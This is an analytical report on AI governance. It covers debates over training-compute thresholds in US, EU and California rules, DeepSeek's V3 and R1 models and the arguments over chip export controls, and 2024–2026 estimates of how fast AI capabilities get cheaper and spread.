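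No model in use in July 2024 met the American threshold, and only a handful would meet the European one. Hooker took this as a sign that governments were preparing for risks they had not specified while paying too little attention to the harm existing models do. She proposed a threshold that moves automatically. Each year regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models, ranked by an index of several measures, which might include compute. The European Union already defines the risk of poverty relatively, as an income below 60 percent of the median, so the line moves as incomes rise.

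Heim and Koessler replied in their August revision that Hooker's essay lacked nuance and described the existing laws inaccurately. They answered that the US government had set its threshold above every existing model because the abilities of unprecedentedly large models are the hardest to predict. Both sides thought compute was a poor measure of risk, and both cited the same estimate that improvements after the main training run can be equivalent to increasing training compute 5 to 20 times. Hooker treated this as a reason to distrust compute counts. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to judge the improved model when choosing a threshold, and perhaps to leave a tenfold margin for future improvements. If those improvements are as large as past ones, a tenfold margin covers only the lower part of the range.

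### How quickly a fixed number goes stale

Hooker argues that a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated and that training compute fails to identify the frontier at any given time. These claims need different evidence. Even if the largest training run always produced the best model, a threshold chosen in 2023 could be badly out of date by 2025. Her leaderboard results mostly support the first claim, because they compare newer small models with older ones. She also compares models by parameter count instead of training operations, and a small model trained on a great deal of text can use as much compute as a larger model trained on less.

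Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given language-model performance by about a factor of three a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, two years later with 10^25 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article that supports thresholds, gives a slightly slower rate, a halving every nine months. The table applies both rates to a model that took 10^25 FLOP in year 0. For comparison, it also shows how large the biggest training runs would become if they started at 10^25 FLOP and kept growing fourfold a year, as they had since 2010.

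| Years later | Needed to match the model, at 3x a year | Needed to match it, halving every 9 months | Largest training runs, at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^27 |

These are historical averages, and the actual rates could be faster or slower. But the two sets of figures diverge so quickly that the exact rates hardly matter. At the average rates, a frontier model after two years would use more than a hundred times the compute needed to match the old model.

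Regulators could change the threshold, but it isn't obvious whether they should raise or lower it. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Dean Ball, a policy writer sceptical of thresholds, explained that a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies as compute gets cheaper. If the government raises it, increasingly capable models fall below it because developers are becoming more efficient. Ball's example was GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months after its release, models with eight billion parameters matched the original version on important benchmarks.

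Heim and Koessler had identified the same dilemma, and they argued that the right response depends on the threshold's purpose. A regulator should raise the threshold as frontier models use more compute if the aim is to see new abilities when they first appear, but lower it, and accept a growing list of companies to supervise, if the aim is to track every model with a given ability. They added that algorithmic progress sets only the fastest rate at which the threshold might need to fall. If society gets better at defending itself against a given ability, the threshold can fall more slowly, or even rise. They also pointed out a possible confusion in the AI Act, which requires the European Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the threshold. Better chips let more companies afford 10^25 operations, but they do not make a model trained with 10^25 operations any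 more dangerous.

California's legislature tried an automatic adjustment in Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Later versions of the bill covered general-purpose models only if their training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. As compute got cheaper, $100 million would have bought a larger training run, so the effective threshold would have risen without an amendment. This would have protected small companies, but older capabilities would have fallen below the threshold sooner than under a fixed compute threshold.

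Later evidence supports the claim that thresholds go stale, and few defenders of thresholds dispute it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly used about 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning alone for Grok 4, its 2025 model, and roughly as much again on the initial training. That total is about 20 times the European threshold and twice the one in the American executive order, which President Trump had revoked by then. Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The Act allows the Commission to change the number but contains no formula for doing so.

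### Whether compute still identifies the frontier

For most of 2024, the case against using training compute to identify the most capable models was weak. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a newsletter article published shortly after the California veto, pointed out that the best language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, but they did not lead the field. GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 had roughly equal abilities and used similar amounts of compute.

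Specialised models are an exception. Hooker notes that one model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded the executive order's lower threshold for biological models sixfold without presenting a clearly different risk from earlier models. She also notes that a developer could easily avoid that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters, can work with biological sequences but would probably have fallen under the general threshold. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure whether thresholds suit specialised biological tools, because so many groups can afford to train them. These cases count against using one kind of rule for every kind of model, but they provide little evidence about whether compute identifies the leading general-purpose models.

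Reasoning models are a more serious problem. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Its score on a difficult mathematics test rose when OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and also when the trained model used more compute on each question. The philosopher Toby Ord analysed what this means for regulation, first in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and eight months later in a revised report for GovAI, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025).

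Ord's main example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds. If it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10^27. The February version gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. Four tenfold increases are then worth 2.8, which gives 10^26.8, or roughly 10^27. But he reports that a tenfold increase in inference has been worth anywhere from a threefold to a tenfold increase in training. Over four steps, that puts the model between about 10^26 and 10^28.

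With many techniques, the gains plateau after compute has increased by a few orders of magnitude, until researchers find a better method. Ord argues that companies were quickly pushing the plateau back, since OpenAI's o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. These are different models, so some of the improvement must have come from training. He also thinks that OpenAI's deep research tool, which is based on o3, "may well" outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP, but he gives no measurement to support this.

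In February Ord wrote that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach of training-compute thresholds". By October he had softened this view, and thought the weaker link between training compute and ability did not by itself justify abandoning thresholds. Developers with large models can spend more on inference too, and he expected the most capable models still to rely on a lot of compute. This is another case of the performance effect, and it suggests that inference scaling does limited damage to the idea that the biggest training runs produce the leading models. The assumption that a model below the threshold is safe to ignore is weakened much more, because somebody who needs a dangerous answer only once can afford 100,000 times the usual compute, if the model can still make use of that much.

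Another part of the 2024 defence has held up less well. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They reasoned that the later stages usually used about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the language models they knew of. If the reports about Grok 4 are right, that method would miss about half of the model's total training compute. The AI Act is less exposed to this problem because one of its recitals includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data in the total. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, since reinforcement learning and inference have both become more important.

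*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests counting inference as well, as a possible fix. Ord pointed out that a training-compute threshold applies to the model itself, whereas one that included inference would depend on how each customer uses the model. He instead proposed covering any model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and any model above perhaps 10^24 FLOP that had also been through the further training that lets it benefit from long reasoning. This would make the law more complicated and its boundary less clear.

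### Reused models and divided training runs

A developer might also keep the official count low by building on existing work. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging an existing model and training it further, and relying on unusually heavy inference.

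If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then expands it with another 6 × 10^25, the total of 1.4 × 10^26 is above the American threshold, although neither stage is. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the executive order left it unclear whether the second stage counted. California's bill would not have covered the expansion, because the starting model was below the threshold. The AI Act would probably count the two stages together, because it refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation.

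Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep thresholds but change the law so that developers can't use these techniques to avoid them. Heim and Koessler had argued against a wider definition that counts later modifications, because outside developers repeatedly modify popular models, and each version would need a new calculation and perhaps new tests. The California bill took a position between these two, under which fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model.

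The Commerce Department had proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers who train large models, and Ball expected the final rule to use a compute threshold. A customer could then stay below the limit at each data centre by splitting a run across three or four of them, a method called decentralised training. Ball did not know how far this could go. The chips have to exchange updates constantly, so the speed of light in the cables becomes a constraint, and nobody had shown that a run could be split between data centres with different owners. But he thought the method would probably improve, since American laboratories, academics and Chinese developers all wanted it to.

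Transformer replied that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it. That argument is persuasive for large American companies, which Ball was not very worried about either, but less so for a hostile state. Dividing a training run does not change its total compute, so any duty that depends on the total still applies, but the regulator loses a way to check the figure. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU still had no independent means of verifying reported compute, and that the United States had not had one under the executive order. Software can recognise AI training in a cooperative cloud data centre with 95% accuracy, but it does worse when a developer spreads the work across several providers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* adds that reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training because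 it requires fewer exchanges between machines.

### What else a regulator could measure

Newsom questioned compute thresholds, suggesting that the government should perhaps look at a system's actual risks, whatever its size. Transformer answered that somebody still has to decide which models to examine. Without a filter, every developer would have to pay for expensive tests for dangerous abilities, mostly on models that obviously lack them, and OpenAI and Google could afford this far more easily than a startup could. The article proposes setting the threshold between the compute used for the current generation of models and that needed for the next, testing every model above it, and raising it if the tests find nothing dangerous. This would keep the threshold current as frontier models grow, but the article deliberately does not address what to do when smaller models gain dangerous abilities.

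The argument about cost has held up better than the claim that compute measures ability. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), still favoured rules based on compute, because only a few companies could do frontier training runs, and each did one or two a year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts Newsom had convened, describes thresholds as compromises between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Ansari goes further in *Beyond Training* (2026), saying it is now "empirically false at the frontier" that training compute determines capability. He relies on other people's work rather than his own tests, and he too would keep thresholds as a preliminary screen.

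*Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI without using compute. A general-purpose system qualifies if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. This threshold adjusts automatically, as Hooker wanted, and it takes account of reinforcement learning and inference however a developer divides its spending. It also has the problems that Heim and Koessler raised about capability tests. Somebody has to run the benchmarks on every plausible candidate, a developer may deliberately score badly, and nobody can apply the definition to a model before it is trained.

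## DeepSeek and the argument over chip controls in early 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, was the most public test of the access effect. It released V3, a general language model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download the weights of both. DeepSeek's free assistant app, launched the same month as R1, set off a worldwide fall in technology shares, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report published by Fidelity. The Biden administration had announced a plan to ration AI chips country by country a week before R1 came out. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes American policy as swinging within days from "extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt".

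### What DeepSeek's papers report

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed for China with slower connections between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the total as 2.788 million chip-hours. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) took 2.664 million of those hours, or about 54 days. The report estimates the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

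R1 began as the pre-trained version of V3. DeepSeek's researchers gave it questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, sampled 16 attempts at each, and reinforced the attempts that reached the right answer. They used 512 H800s, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this stage took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. With about 5% more compute than V3's training used, R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, compared with 39.2% for V3 and 79.2% for o1. R1 scored lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and much lower on short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek ran these tests itself and took o1's results from OpenAI's reports.

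The $5.576 million covers only the official training run. DeepSeek's engineers say it leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data, and a price per chip-hour also excludes salaries. R1's figure likewise omits preparatory experiments with a smaller model on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Bank of America's analysts called the V3 figure "misleading" for these reasons, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. But DeepSeek had disclosed the exclusions beside the number, and the mistake was comparing one training run with a rival's whole budget. A fairer comparison is with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost "a few $10M's to train", according to a quotation in the forum thread *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

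Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to a common rule of thumb that multiplies the weights used for each token by the number of training tokens and then by six. That is about a third of the European threshold, and R1's extra training hardly changes the total. By January 2025, R1 was an example of what concerned Ord, a capable reasoning model below the thresholds.

### How V3 saved compute

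V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. Most of its layers have 256 small networks, called experts, and one more that every token passes through. A learned rule sends each token to eight of the 256. The design works badly if the rule keeps choosing the same few experts, so after each training step DeepSeek's engineers made overloaded experts slightly less likely to be chosen and underused ones slightly more likely. Google had used the basic design for translation in 2020, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes that V3 was "not an out-of-the-blue breakthrough".

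Another technique, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. A language model keeps a record of every earlier token to refer back to, and in a long conversation this record takes up much of a chip's memory. With the standard method, a model of V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 576 and reconstructs the rest when needed. DeepSeek had already used this technique in its previous model. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the technique and the expert design had made DeepSeek's models so cheap to run that they started a price war among Chinese developers.

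The engineers also did most of the multiplication with eight-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. Eight bits can represent at most 256 values, so a single extreme number can spoil the precision of all the numbers scaled with it. They therefore scaled the numbers in small groups and added up the results at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

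The remaining large saving came from reducing delays caused by traffic between chips. The experts sit on different chips, so every token has to travel between them, and without special measures the chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to at most four servers, scheduled calculations to run while data was in transit, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle the traffic. They considered this last measure wasteful and asked chipmakers to make it unnecessary. Of all the savings, this is the one that American rules most plausibly prompted, because the H800's slow connections made it legal to sell. However, the engineers attribute the bottleneck to spreading experts over many servers, a problem any developer of such a model would face.

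### Two readings of the result

If a company could match OpenAI using inferior chips, denying China the best chips seemed pointless. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further, arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because engineers there were learning to use limited computing resources more efficiently, while American chipmakers lost sales.

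Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, who had moved to the think tank RAND, answered a week later in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that V3 was an ordinary example of the access effect. Given the pace of earlier gains, a cheap GPT-4-class model was predictable. CNAS had projected that the final training run for such a model would cost $4 million in 2024, close to DeepSeek's figure.

Comparing V3 with Meta's Llama 3 makes V3 look less ordinary, but it exaggerates DeepSeek's lead over the best methods of the day. Epoch AI notes that V3 matched or exceeded the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights, with about a tenth of the compute typical of comparable models. At the usual threefold improvement a year, a tenfold saving takes about two years, yet Meta had released that model only five months earlier. Llama uses all its weights on every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, so most of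 the gap comes from Meta's decision not to use a mixture-of-experts design.

Lin and Heim also argued that the controls had never really applied to the chips DeepSeek used. The company had bought 10,000 A100s before the first rule, and Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023. If the Commerce Department had closed that gap at once, they argued, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, a later chip for the Chinese market with 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. Nobody outside the company knows exactly which chips it owned. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the same time, Heim mentioned a report of 20,000 A100s.

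The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) adds that the controls are meant to limit a country's total compute more than any single project. It also quotes the best-known evidence for this reading, a remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that money had never been his problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang said this in July 2024, before V3 and R1, so the remark shows that he considered chips his main constraint while his company was developing the new methods, but not how far those methods eased the shortage.

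In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei (2025) also denied that the releases weakened the case for controls. He runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier. He judged that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, at a good deal lower cost (quoted in Kowatek, *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*). He thought reasoning models were at a "crossover point", where several companies could briefly produce good ones because nobody had yet spent much on the new kind of training. He expected this period to end once the leading companies scaled up that training.

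A compute lead still matters. On a cluster of 20,000 H100s, like the one Amazon was planning in 2023, V3's entire training would take about six days if nothing were lost in scaling. The owner could run it about 60 times a year and learn from the failures, or use DeepSeek's published methods in one much larger run. American companies therefore also benefit from these techniques, through the performance effect.

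The claim that scarcity caused the innovation is harder to dismiss. Lin and Heim reply that American companies work on efficiency too, and that startups with few chips would lead the field if scarcity made people more inventive. This shows that plentiful chips help overall, but scarcity could still push engineers towards efficiency. The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that the controls forced DeepSeek's team to look for tricks, but adds that nobody would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90% of their chips. Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited H100s, but the controls probably affected what its engineers worked on. DeepSeek published the results, so its competitors also gained from them.

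### Why efficiency can raise spending on compute

Investors who sold chip shares assumed that developers would buy fewer chips if each model needed fewer. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied with the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource once they use it more efficiently. Epoch AI agreed that demand for chips would grow but disagreed with the analogy, because greater efficiency does not always increase total use. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total use, and better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved drivers money.

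The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch from other things to AI as AI gets cheaper. In the textbook model with a constant elasticity σ, where P is the price of AI relative to everything else:

spending on AI ÷ spending on everything else ∝ P^(1 − σ)

The effect of better algorithms on AI spending depends on how readily AI can replace other inputs, such as human labour, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If better algorithms halve the price of AI, spending on AI relative to other inputs doubles when σ is 2, stays the same when σ is 1, and falls by about 30% when σ is 0.5. Efficiency therefore raises AI's share of spending only if σ is above 1.

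As evidence that AI meets this condition, Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. This shows that efficiency gains do not always reduce spending, but it does not isolate their effect, since investors were also responding to better products. The history of ordinary computers supports both sides. Computers grew from a negligible share of American output in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, and then their share declined although they kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the market became saturated.

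The same could happen to AI if it stays at the level of a good chatbot. Epoch AI expects otherwise because it thinks AI will be able to do much of the work people are now paid for. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy and computing hardware about 0.6%, so a complete replacement of labour could raise the hardware share a hundredfold. The argument depends on this forecast of what AI will be able to do. DeepSeek's methods fit the argument well, since they also work on the largest models and so give big developers a reason to train bigger ones.

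### Shortages after the episode

Evidence on whether Chinese companies were short of chips was mixed. The historian Chris Miller pointed out in the same ChinaTalk interview that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States, which would be odd in a shortage. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had also not increased their investment as steadily as American firms had. Miller thought demand might be weak, or the companies might fear what chatbots would say about Xi Jinping.

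By early 2026 demand was no longer weak. According to an Asia Society commentary that argues for tight controls, Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, had to limit new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of their previous daily number because demand overwhelmed its servers. DeepSeek's service also degraded regularly, though this can happen for reasons other than a lack of chips. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 DeepSeek was seeking money to expand its computing capacity, among other plans. Liang told investors at a 2026 meeting that the shortage of AI talent was a passing phase, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. DeepSeek was best known for using less compute, and its plans to acquire more fit the rebound argument, though one company's plans are slight evidence about a whole market.

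Some evidence also supports the view that the controls were futile. The Asia Society commentary accepts that Chinese laboratories built globally competitive models with a fraction of the compute available to Americans, and it says Chinese open models, led by DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, account for nearly 30% of open-model use worldwide. Anyone who expected the controls to keep China from making good models within three years was wrong. But usage is a poor measure of how close these models are to the best closed American ones, because free models attract users for reasons other than capability. The two views are partly about different things, since a country can have enough chips to train a strong model but too few to offer it to everyone who wants it.

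### From training runs to chip stocks

Reasoning models made the number of chips available to run models more important. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim gives the example of a model that used to answer in one second and now takes ten, occupying chips that could have served other people. A country with too few chips might offer a model to one million users instead of ten million. Its developers would collect less revenue and less data for the next model, and have fewer AI agents to help with research. The smallest unit DeepSeek uses to serve V3 has 352 chips, 32 to process users' questions and 320 to generate the answers. That is more than two-thirds of the number that trained V3 into R1.

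This changed which chips seemed important. Lin and Heim wanted controls on the H20, which is slow at training but has fast memory, and memory speed matters most when a model is generating answers. A controlled country can usually gather enough chips for one good training run, so supporters of the controls also began to judge them by the country's total stock of chips, which limits how many experiments its researchers can run and how many people it can serve.

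Because of the access effect, a limit on total chips does little to stop anyone from gaining a particular ability, and Heim accepted in the same interview that this makes it hard to base national security arguments on specific capabilities. R1's weights were already public, and Rhodium Group's analysts thought the model's largest effect was to open the new reasoning methods to developers everywhere. The Foundation for American Innovation wanted stricter chip controls, but it expected models of GPT-4's generation to "diffuse by default" and thought that licensing their release would probably fail. It recommended that governments prepare defences instead, as Pilz and colleagues had in 2023. Miller suggested that if the controls mainly limit how widely a country can use AI, they have more to do with its productivity than with particular national security uses.

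## How fast capabilities get cheaper and spread, as measured in 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek-V3 is only one model, so it can't show how fast capabilities generally get cheaper and spread. During 2025 and 2026, researchers used data on hundreds of models to estimate how much less compute a given ability takes each year and how fast the price of using it falls. They also measured how many months open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Most of the results suggest faster diffusion than Pilz and colleagues assumed in 2023, but the estimates differ widely, partly because the studies measured different things.

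### Training compute for a given ability

The threefold yearly saving in compute that researchers often cited in the 2024 dispute over thresholds comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses results from 2012 to 2023 for more than 200 language models, scored on how well they predict the next word in standard collections of text. It fits a scaling law in which the same model size and amount of data count for more each year. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly reduction by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3.

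Even this interval is probably too narrow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece whose author worked on several of these estimates, gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 times for the same study after a data update. It also describes Parker Whitfill's objection that the fit assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time. That assumption is false, and Whitfill argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. The study also leaves out post-training, the stage that turned V3 into R1.

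Measuring progress on harder tasks is difficult because developers' models max out most tests within a year or two. An early model scores zero on a hard test, a recent model scores nearly 100% on an easy one, and no single test separates them all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by fitting 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, to one scale. Google DeepMind paid for the work. For each model and test they assume:

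score = S(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty. α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and S is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can go on the same scale because other models took both tests.

The next step relates capability to training compute, F:

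C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b represents the quality of the developer's methods and data. To find k, Ho and colleagues needed models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. They had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so ln F could fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, a year without any loss of capability. The compute needed for a given capability could therefore fall by a factor of e^1.77, or about six, each year.

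The result depends heavily on those twelve models. The saving is a factor of about 4 a year with k from the Llama 2 family and about 20 with k from Llama 3.1. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from 1 (no saving) to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. They also tracked the models with the highest b, whether or not these were the most capable of their time, and got a central estimate of a factor of 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

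### Why catching up costs less than leading

The sixfold estimate for the frontier is of how much compute a developer using last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. Nobody can observe this because nobody built such a model with those methods. The compute a follower saves is easier to observe, because a researcher can note when a model first reached a given score and then look for later models that reached it with less compute.

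In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach a given test score falls. He chose a series of score levels on an index that averages ten common tests, and for each level drew a line through the models that set a new low for compute between 2023 and 2025. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average that gives more weight to the levels with better data falls about 60-fold. The individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and the highest figure comes from a level where the first model used a lot of compute. That model was Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. Scher points out that algorithms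 did not improve tenfold in that week. Taking other evidence into account, he estimates a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

A reader argued in the comments on Scher's post that the result was largely due to two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both, and the average fell from about 60 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The reader withdrew that claim but still thought the method too sensitive to arbitrary choices. Yet when both forecast how much less compute it would take to match a particular DeepSeek model a year later, Scher said about 20 times less and the reader about 13. Ho and colleagues had tried the same approach on their own data and found a median of around 10, with a range of 2 to 400. They put it in an appendix because they thought it unreliable.

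Catching up takes less compute than leading for several reasons. Followers know that the target is reachable, and sometimes how the leader reached it. They can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for 3% of its training compute. Such figures leave out the compute used to train the original model. Developers may also optimise later models for the tests themselves, in which case the measurements overstate the saving.

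Some of the cost also moves from training to use. Scher compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used about a tenth as much training compute as the older Qwen2.5-72B and beat it when allowed to reason at length. But it was more expensive to run, because it used many more tokens to reach an answer. Scher doesn't think this matters much for catastrophic risk, since the cost of running the model is usually small compared with an attacker's budget.

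The table applies these rates to the $100 million model from the 2023 example, with hardware price-performance still doubling every two years. The waiting times are calculated from the published rates, not observed. Epoch AI's figure, which includes post-training, is its author's best guess, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Source of the rate | Wait for a $5 million developer | Wait for a $100,000 developer |
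|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 4.8 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.4 years | 3.2 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 1.1 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 1.0 year | 2.2 years |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 0.7 years | 1.6 years |

At the rates available in 2023, the $5 million developer waited 2.4 years. The catch-up rates better reflect that developer's position, but they depend partly on what leaders allow. A follower who can't query the leader's model or download a similar one can't distil it, and would probably face something closer to the frontier rate. None of these figures include the experiments that come before a successful training run.

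### The price of using a model

Most people who want a capability will rent access to a model rather than train one. Scher cites Epoch AI data in which the price per token fell by a factor of 9, 40 or 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. An OpenAI blog post called a factor of 40 a year "a reasonable estimate".

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a much slower decline, with the price of achieving a given test score falling by a factor of five to ten per year between April 2024 and November 2025. Their estimate is lower mainly because they multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it needed to complete a whole test, then compared models with equal scores. This matters for reasoning models, which can have a low price per token and still be expensive because they write so many tokens. Their data also begin a year or more after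 the launch of ChatGPT, so they miss any unusually steep early falls, and they include almost ten times as many models per test as Epoch AI's series.

Prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on graduate-level science questions and 11.7 on competition mathematics. On a test of software repairs, the central estimate was 4.7, but the 90% interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen at all. On the science questions, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year among the models with the best scores and 1.7 among the weakest group.

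Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of these declines. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it, and shrinking profit margins should explain little of the fall. On the science questions, open-weight prices fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves 3.2 for algorithms (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). On the mathematics test, the factor left for algorithms was almost the same, 3.3, but the price for all models fell two and a half times as fast as for open-weight models alone. This suggests that a large part of the total decline came from companies undercutting each other. That part of the decline can't go on for long, because companies can cut their margins only so far.

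*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay revised in February 2026, compares this result with the eight-month halving and a guess by Amodei of about fourfold a year. The three nearly agree, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks because one figure describes the cost of running a model and another the cost of pre-training it. Methods that make a model cheaper to train may not make it cheaper to run, and reasoning models can raise the cost of running a model even as the cost of training it falls.

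### What developers with little compute can do

Like the 2023 model, all the waiting times above assume that a better method saves the same share of compute for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models with and without the main innovations since 2017. Together, changes such as better ways of normalising a network's internal values cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. They had started from an estimate that all innovations between 2012 and 2023 cut it by a factor of 22,000.

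The missing compute savings seem to appear only at scale. When the researchers compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extended the curves to the size of 2023 training runs, they could account for a total reduction in compute of about 3,360 times. Two changes that help more as compute grows, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, produced 88% of that reduction (on a logarithmic scale). The remaining reduction is a factor of about 2.6 over eleven years, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts to roughly 9% a year.

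This matters most for the smallest developer in the example. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler used, the individual's $100,000 buys about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI calculates that the curves from these experiments imply an improvement of 2.2 times a year at around 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, the individual would wait six years for the $100 million model, about as long as under Pilz and colleagues' figures. The calculation is fragile because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP and the curves are extrapolated a million times further. The experiments also didn't test post-training or better data, and the essay's author suspects that better data explain much of the recent progress.

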